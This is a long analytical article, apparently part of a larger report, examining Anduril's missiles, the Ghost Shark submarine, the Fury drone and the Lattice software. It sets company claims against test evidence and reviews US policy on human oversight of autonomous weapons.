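Anduril's 2023 press release claimed that Roadrunner-M could carry three times the warhead of "similar offerings on the market," with ten times the one-way range and three times the maneuverability. Trevithick quoted the claim and added that it was unclear which weapons Anduril meant. He said existing interceptors seemed simpler and more narrowly focused, and gave Coyote Block 2 as a prime example. If Anduril meant Coyote, the claimed advantages are less surprising, because Roadrunner-M costs two or three times as much. He also mentioned that the 358, an Iranian missile, can loiter, so the general idea wasn't new.

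He pressed harder when Anduril unveiled the Barracuda missiles in 2024. The smallest of the three sizes carries 35 pounds for up to 85 nautical miles, and the largest carries 100 pounds for up to 500 miles. Anduril said the family was "30 percent cheaper on average than other solutions" and took half as long to produce as its competitors.

In TWZ's *Anduril Introduces Barracuda-M That Aims To Disrupt The Cruise Missile Market*, Trevithick objected that the company hadn't compared Barracuda directly with any existing missile, and that an average across such different weapons could cover a wide range of prices. His examples were the Hellfire, a small missile that helicopters carry, which costs a little over $210,000, and the JASSM, a long-range cruise missile, which costs more than $1 million. A price 30 percent lower would be about $150,000 for the Hellfire and at least $700,000 for the JASSM,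 so a buyer can't work out Barracuda's price from the percentage without knowing which missile Anduril had in mind.

The Pentagon still signed a framework agreement in May 2026 for at least 3,000 surface-launched Barracuda-500Ms over three years, according to Anduril's announcement in ASDNews (2026). In 2024, Anduril offered this largest size only for launch from aircraft. A thousand missiles a year would be nearly twice the output of the cruise missile that Brose complained in 2023 was being produced too slowly. The agreement is strong evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the missiles deliver a 30 percent saving.

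### From Dive-LD to Ghost Shark

Anduril entered the submarine business by buying a smaller company with a design, as it later did with fighters. In February 2022 it acquired Dive Technologies, which made the Dive-LD (for "large displacement"), an uncrewed submarine that is 19 feet long, weighs 2.8 tons and has a 3D-printed exterior. The submarine can work at depths of 6,000 meters for up to ten days, according to TWZ's *This Is Australia’s Testbed For Its Upcoming ‘Ghost Shark’ Unmanned Combat Submarines*.

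At a ceremony in December 2022, Australia received a Dive-LD as a testbed for a much larger vehicle and named the larger vehicle Ghost Shark. Rear Admiral Peter Quinn said the navy would use the Dive-LD to try out equipment and work out what Ghost Shark should do. According to an author's note, TWZ changed its article's headline and text to make clear that the submarine pictured was only the testbed.

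Quinn expected Ghost Shark to be about the size of a school bus. The Australian Department of Defence (2022) quoted him as saying such vessels are typically 10 to 30 meters long. Anduril and the Australian government agreed to share the cost of three prototypes over three years. TWZ valued the deal at about $100 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024, a difference that is mostly due to currency. Kerr, in *Australia's future extra-large UUV named 'Ghost Shark'*, valued it at 140 million Australian dollars, or 95 million US dollars.

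The Australians had expected the first Ghost Shark prototype at the end of 2025, but Anduril showed it in April 2024. Newdick covered the unveiling in TWZ's *Australia’s Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Breaks Cover* and gave considerable space to Alex Luck, a skeptical Australia-based journalist. Luck doubted that Anduril could deliver such an ambitious vehicle in three years. He thought surveillance was its most plausible use and struggled to see how something that size could carry a meaningful weapon for attacking targets on land.

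He was too pessimistic about the schedule. Janes reported that Anduril delivered all three prototypes in 2025, and Australia announced a production contract that September. His doubts about the submarine's capabilities were harder to settle because hardly anybody outside the program knew what it carried.

### What Ghost Shark carries

Shane Arnott, Anduril's senior vice president for engineering, explained Ghost Shark's design to Trevithick (2024) in *Everything We Just Learned About The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine*. The nose and tail are separate pieces, and hull sections for payloads fit between them. Each section has its own power and data connections, and a customer can fill it with whatever fits. A bigger load needs more sections. Ghost Shark can release payloads in different directions because it doesn't have the big masts that get in the way on the backs of many other large underwater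 drones.

Arnott's description of this as "in effect, unlimited flexibility" is a sales pitch. Each extra section takes energy to move through the water, and Anduril doesn't publish the range. Still, Arnott said customers had asked about more than a dozen new payloads.

He also often called Ghost Shark a "mothership," meaning it could carry smaller drones toward a target and release them. Lattice would coordinate the group, which is especially useful underwater because the submarine may be out of contact with its operators.

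The secrecy is partly strategic. Quinn said in 2022 that Australia wouldn't give adversaries specifics, and that they would have to assume every such submarine was watching them and might be armed. In TWZ's *Our First Look At The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Underwater*, Trevithick noticed that the top of the mast appeared to be blurred out in the first underwater footage, which the Australian military released in October 2024. The secrecy may well help deter an enemy, but it also leaves taxpayers unable to judge what they are getting for the money.

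Australia revealed three payloads for the Ghost Shark uncrewed submarine on October 19, 2026. They included sea mines and a swarm of Altius-600s, drones that loiter before attacking, according to *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (Arthur, 2026). *Ghost Shark Extra-Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles' Payload Bay Seen For First Time* (Newdick, 2026) also listed missions to deliver supplies to the seabed. The next day, *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) described new video of a 12-tube drone launcher and two masts that the submarine can raise.

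Some guesses from 2024 were good. Newdick suggested that Ghost Shark might launch aerial drones, and Luck thought it might be useful in mine warfare, though he called this pure speculation. Luck's doubts about land attack may also prove right. Twelve small drones could be very useful for scouting or hitting a radar, but they are a modest arsenal for a submarine.

### Ghost Shark and Boeing's Orca

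The obvious comparison is Orca, the extra-large uncrewed submarine that Boeing is building for the US Navy. By late 2022, Orca was $242 million over budget and three years late, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The overrun was about two and a half times the value of Australia's whole prototype deal. Boeing delivered the first Orca in December 2023, and five more were due in 2024, according to Naval News' *First Look at the US Navy’s Orca XLUUV with Massive Payload Module*. The GAO's figures are now four years old and may not reflect the program's current condition.

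Anduril clearly did better on schedule, with three prototypes in three years. The costs are much harder to compare because Orca is larger, Anduril put its own money into Ghost Shark, and neither Anduril nor Australia has published the specifications that would show whether the two can do the same work. The site's articles also disagree about Orca's first job. Newdick wrote in April 2024 that it would sweep mines, while Trevithick wrote that October that it would lay them.

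The production contract doesn't give a unit price either. It is worth A$1.7 billion, or about US$1.12 billion, for an undisclosed number of submarines, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril Australia shows first Ghost Shark for RAN at factory opening*. That would be A$85 million each for 20 submarines, or A$42.5 million each for 40. David Goodrich, who runs Anduril Australia, told Janes that the first production vehicle was on track for delivery in January 2026 and that many more would follow. The payload announcement that October showed progress in the program but didn't include the number of submarines the navy had received.

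Anduril has wanted American customers from early on. It built an extra Ghost Shark with its own money and showed it in Hawaii in 2024, during a large US-led naval exercise. Arnott hoped to fit it with payloads made entirely in the United States. He said two factories, one in Australia and one in the United States, would build both submarines and payloads.

Factory capacity is a poor guide to orders for the Dive-LD, as it is for Fury. The Dive-LD in Australia is a single test vehicle, and Arnott was talking about factories for Ghost Shark. The US Navy shipyard contract that Udinmwen reported is a much larger commitment, but its value is a ceiling on spending and can't be converted into a number of submarines.

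## What does the software decide, and how well has it worked?

Anduril sells Lattice as an AI platform that connects all these autonomous machines and lets them work in teams "under human supervision." Its mesh network lets machines relay data through one another instead of through a central hub. Anduril has demonstrated some of this to reporters, but much of the rest is known only from its executives' descriptions.

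### What Lattice has been shown to do

The best public account of Lattice in use comes from a Roadrunner test in November 2023 at Jackass Flats, Nevada. Bloomberg observed the test, and TWZ added Bloomberg's account to its own story. One of Anduril's Sentry towers, which carry sensors to watch the ground and sky, spotted a target drone and sent its speed and trajectory to Lattice. The operator received pictures of the drone. Once Roadrunner was in the air, it also sent sensor data and imagery to Lattice. Lattice combined the data from the tower and Roadrunner, and passed the target from one to the other.

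In 2023, Brose told The War Zone about a much more ambitious system in which each Fury would be a node in a network. Each aircraft would process its own sensor data on board and send the others only a small amount of high-priority information, since radio links are likely to be poor in a war. The network would combine several aircraft's views of a target, recognize targets automatically, and reroute data as aircraft joined or dropped out.

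Brose called running such a network the main challenge for these systems, but he was describing what the software would have to do and reported no test results. He didn't say how many aircraft Lattice had connected or how much jamming it could tolerate. The Roadrunner test doesn't show how well the software runs a network either, because with one interceptor and one target, it didn't have to assign weapons to targets or reorganize a group after losing an interceptor.

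### Whose software flies Fury?

In 2023, Brose offered to let the government put another company's software on Fury or buy Lattice for other companies' aircraft. Blue Force had planned for outside software before Anduril bought the company. In 2022, Van Timmeren said Blue Force was leaving Fury's mission computer open, with enough processing power for whatever software the government wanted to add.

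In September 2025, Levin said Anduril was writing Fury's "platform autonomy," which handles taxiing, takeoff and landing. Other vendors would work on the mission autonomy, though Anduril expected Lattice to play some part in that too, according to TWZ's *Anduril's Fury Will Take Off For The First Time* (2025).

The outside vendor is Shield AI, whose Hivemind software is meant to take over from a human pilot or operator. In February 2026, the company announced that it had been chosen after a competitive evaluation and that Hivemind was already on Fury for ground tests, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force deploys open autonomy system*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* describes Shield AI as the developer of the YFQ-44A's operational software.

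The arrangement is good for the Air Force, which can replace weak software without replacing the aircraft. But it means that a successful Fury flight isn't necessarily evidence that Lattice works well, because Shield AI's software may be responsible for what the aircraft does after Anduril's software handles the takeoff.

### Roadrunner's intercept and Fury's first flight

In the Roadrunner test, a human was clearly in the loop and made all the important decisions. The operator looked at the pictures, manually marked the drone as hostile, launched Roadrunner and later ordered it to attack. The software tracked the drone and guided the interceptor toward it. This is the easiest of Anduril's tests to assess because an outside news organization described it step by step.

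The test showed that Roadrunner could find and reach a drone, but not that its warhead would destroy one. Lattice displayed a successful intercept after a proximity sensor registered that Roadrunner had come close enough to the target, which was not destroyed. Anduril designed the test this way so that it could fly the aircraft back and demonstrate its vertical landing.

Fury's first flight, in October 2025, tested flight autonomy. A month earlier, Anduril vice president Diem Salmon had explained that in taxi tests, someone pressed a button and the aircraft drove itself to designated points and back. Takeoff and landing would work the same way, with "no stick and throttle," and in between the aircraft would follow a route that people had planned. People on the ground would still oversee the aircraft.

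The software therefore had to decide how to move the controls, but not where to go or what to do there. TWZ pointed out that older drones such as the Global Hawk and the Reaper can already take off and land themselves to varying degrees. Anduril claimed that a new design had rarely, if ever, done so on its first flight. Levin said Anduril also chose automatic takeoff and landing for a practical reason, because it had no ground station from which a pilot could do either, and building one would have been a step backwards.

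Levin said his engineers wrote the software using detailed simulations, but when they ran it with the real hardware, something usually didn't match and they had to go back and fix it. The first flight is good evidence that they eventually got the basics working, but it doesn't show much about how the software would perform in combat, where the route changes and someone is trying to shoot the aircraft down.

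### The missile shot and the F-22 test

In July 2026, Fury fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the steps before the shot. Fury first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling. The team then tested the data link between the aircraft and the weapon in simulation to make sure the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.

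The Air Force said that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator." In the same release, however, General Dale White said such tests showed that the drones could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

The two statements are compatible if a person approves each shot and the software then carries out the steps needed to fire. They would conflict if the pilot could set the parameters in advance, for example by marking out an area and a type of target, and let the aircraft fire at anything that met them. The Air Force's first statement seems to rule that out, but the release doesn't include the parameters. They are the most important missing detail because they could leave the software anything from almost no choice to a great deal.

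Accounts of the missile also conflict. In *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, Stassis (2026) quoted an Air Force spokesperson who said it was inert. In *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, D'Urso (2026) thought it looked live because it had a brown band, which indicates fuel, and a yellow one, which indicates an explosive warhead. Only the yellow band contradicts the spokesperson, since any missile needs fuel to fly. Either way, Fury hasn't yet been shown hitting a real aircraft.

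The October 2026 test was closer to how the Air Force wants to use these drones. In *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, Stassis (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave a Fury high-level directives, which its onboard software interpreted and carried out in real time. The drone maneuvered and performed simulated combat tasks.

Trevithick's headline accurately called it a first for the FQ-44, but an F-22 pilot had controlled another company's drone a year earlier. On October 21, 2025, the pilot used a tablet to command a General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025).

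How much Fury decided for itself depends on what the pilot asked for. "Search that area and report what you find" would leave the software much more to work out than "turn north and climb." "High-level" suggests a command closer to the first, but the published accounts don't give the wording. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) also reports that the test involved only one drone. The 2005 X-45A test that impressed Rogoway was more ambitious, at least in coordination, because two aircraft worked out between themselves which one should attack a simulated radar.

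### Ghost Shark out of contact

A Fury pilot can approve an attack only while the radio link works. A submarine usually has no such link, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. Ghost Shark can raise a mast to communicate, but the mast could reveal its position, so for much of a mission nobody may be able to approve its actions.

This doesn't matter much if Ghost Shark is only listening or delivering supplies to the seabed, but it becomes a problem if the submarine uses weapons. A commander could choose targets before it leaves port, though that works much better for fixed targets, such as a pier, than for moving ships. The submarine could also come up to get a commander's decision, or the navy could let the software choose targets.

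The payloads that Australia revealed in October 2026 raise different problems. People can decide beforehand where the Ghost Shark submarine should lay sea mines, but a mine later goes off without human approval. The Altius drones may be easier to supervise than the submarine that carries them, because they can use ordinary radio once airborne. Whether Ghost Shark could launch them without human permission is a separate question.

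Arnott said Lattice would coordinate Ghost Shark and its smaller drones, but he didn't explain what the submarine would be allowed to do if it lost contact in the middle of an attack. The videos and photographs of masts and launch tubes don't show this either. Ghost Shark may need to make decisions on its own more than any other Anduril weapon discussed here, but there is less public evidence of how it would do so than there is for the others.

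### What US policy requires

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though many people assume it does. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human involvement, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive was meant to reduce the risk of unintended attacks, whether from human error, bad code, lost communications or enemy hacking.

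A revised version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons took effect on January 25, 2023, and created a working group to help senior officials review such weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, though "appropriate" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

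The Air Force's promise about its combat drones is therefore stricter than the general policy, and the service could relax it without breaking the directive. Officials have left themselves some room to do so. In 2022, Major General Scott Jobe expected a person flying nearby to approve attacks with a button or a screen, "at least early on," according to DefenseScoop's *Live, live, die* (2022). When the drones began carrying inert missiles, officials said humans would keep the authority to release weapons throughout developmental testing, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By July 2026, the Air Force had made a firmer commitment, though only in a press release, which called human oversight a "foundational principle" of the program and set no time limit.

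On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and calling for a review every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim was to make sure autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 version is the safest guide to the rules but may already be out of date.

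The rushed timetable worried some in Congress. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, though that did not make them law.

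The Pentagon has pushed in the other direction. In January, Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

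People don't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The definitions matter for Fury, which flies itself but isn't an autonomous weapon under the 2012 definition if a person does choose every target. A change to the software could make it one without visibly changing the aircraft.

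### Large numbers and human judgment

Brose told The War Zone in 2023 that "large quantities of lower-cost autonomous systems" would increasingly decide military competition, and that a war in the Pacific would need systems with long range, high speed and a large payload. He also argued that the Air Force was shrinking and short of pilots, so it would have to rely more on machines, even for training. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither requires the machines to choose their own targets.

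Drones are harder for people to supervise in large numbers. In 2021, Bledsoe wanted one operator to watch four to eight Furies in training. The operator would load several "plays" into each aircraft, check that it could fly them, and step in with a few prepared commands. This puts a human "on the loop," a phrase Van Timmeren used two years later when he talked about moving people out of the loop. The arrangement is sensible for mock combat, but in a real battle, a pilot who has to approve every shot by eight drones while flying a fighter may slow the drones down or start approving shots without really looking at them.

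In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, Ray Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. He begins in August 2009 in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, where his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight. The title is an awkward start to his argument, since the people who fired had human judgment. A supporter of autonomy could also reply that software doesn't get tired during a long fight.

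That reply is convincing only if the software is at least as good at identifying targets, and none of Fury's public tests has measured this. The July target was digital, and the October combat tasks were simulated. Roadrunner's operator identified the drone himself. Until someone tests the software on targets that are hard to identify, the case for letting it choose targets rests mostly on the hope that it will identify them well.

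### Failures reported in 2025

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures in Anduril's weapons. The most important for Lattice came in May of that year, when more than a dozen drone boats running the software failed during a Navy exercise off California. Sailors warned that such problems could lead to deaths. That summer, a mechanical fault damaged Fury's engine in a ground test. In August, a test of Anvil, Anduril's small drone interceptor, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

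The newspaper also reported that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after the drones crashed or missed their targets. Ghost Shark now carries drones from the same family.

Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons and that these didn't reveal any fundamental flaw in its technology. That is a fair answer for Fury's engine, because companies test engines on the ground so that they fail there and not in the air, and Fury flew a few months later. It is less satisfying for Altius, because the soldiers were using it in a war, not helping to develop it.

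The boats are the most worrying case because Anduril's main promise for Lattice is that it can manage many machines at once, and the exercise was a rare test of that outside the company's control. One bad exercise doesn't prove that the software can't do it, and Anduril has had time to fix the faults. But the tests of Fury and Roadrunner involved far fewer machines, so they can't show that the faults have been fixed.

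The engine damage also shows the limits of TWZ's access to Anduril. In September 2025, after the ground test, Salmon and Levin briefed TWZ and other outlets on why Fury hadn't flown yet. TWZ then reported that software was the main cause of the delay and didn't mention a damaged engine. Software may well have been the main cause, but readers who relied on that briefing would have learned only about the software delay, which Anduril was happy to explain and presented as a sign of ambition.
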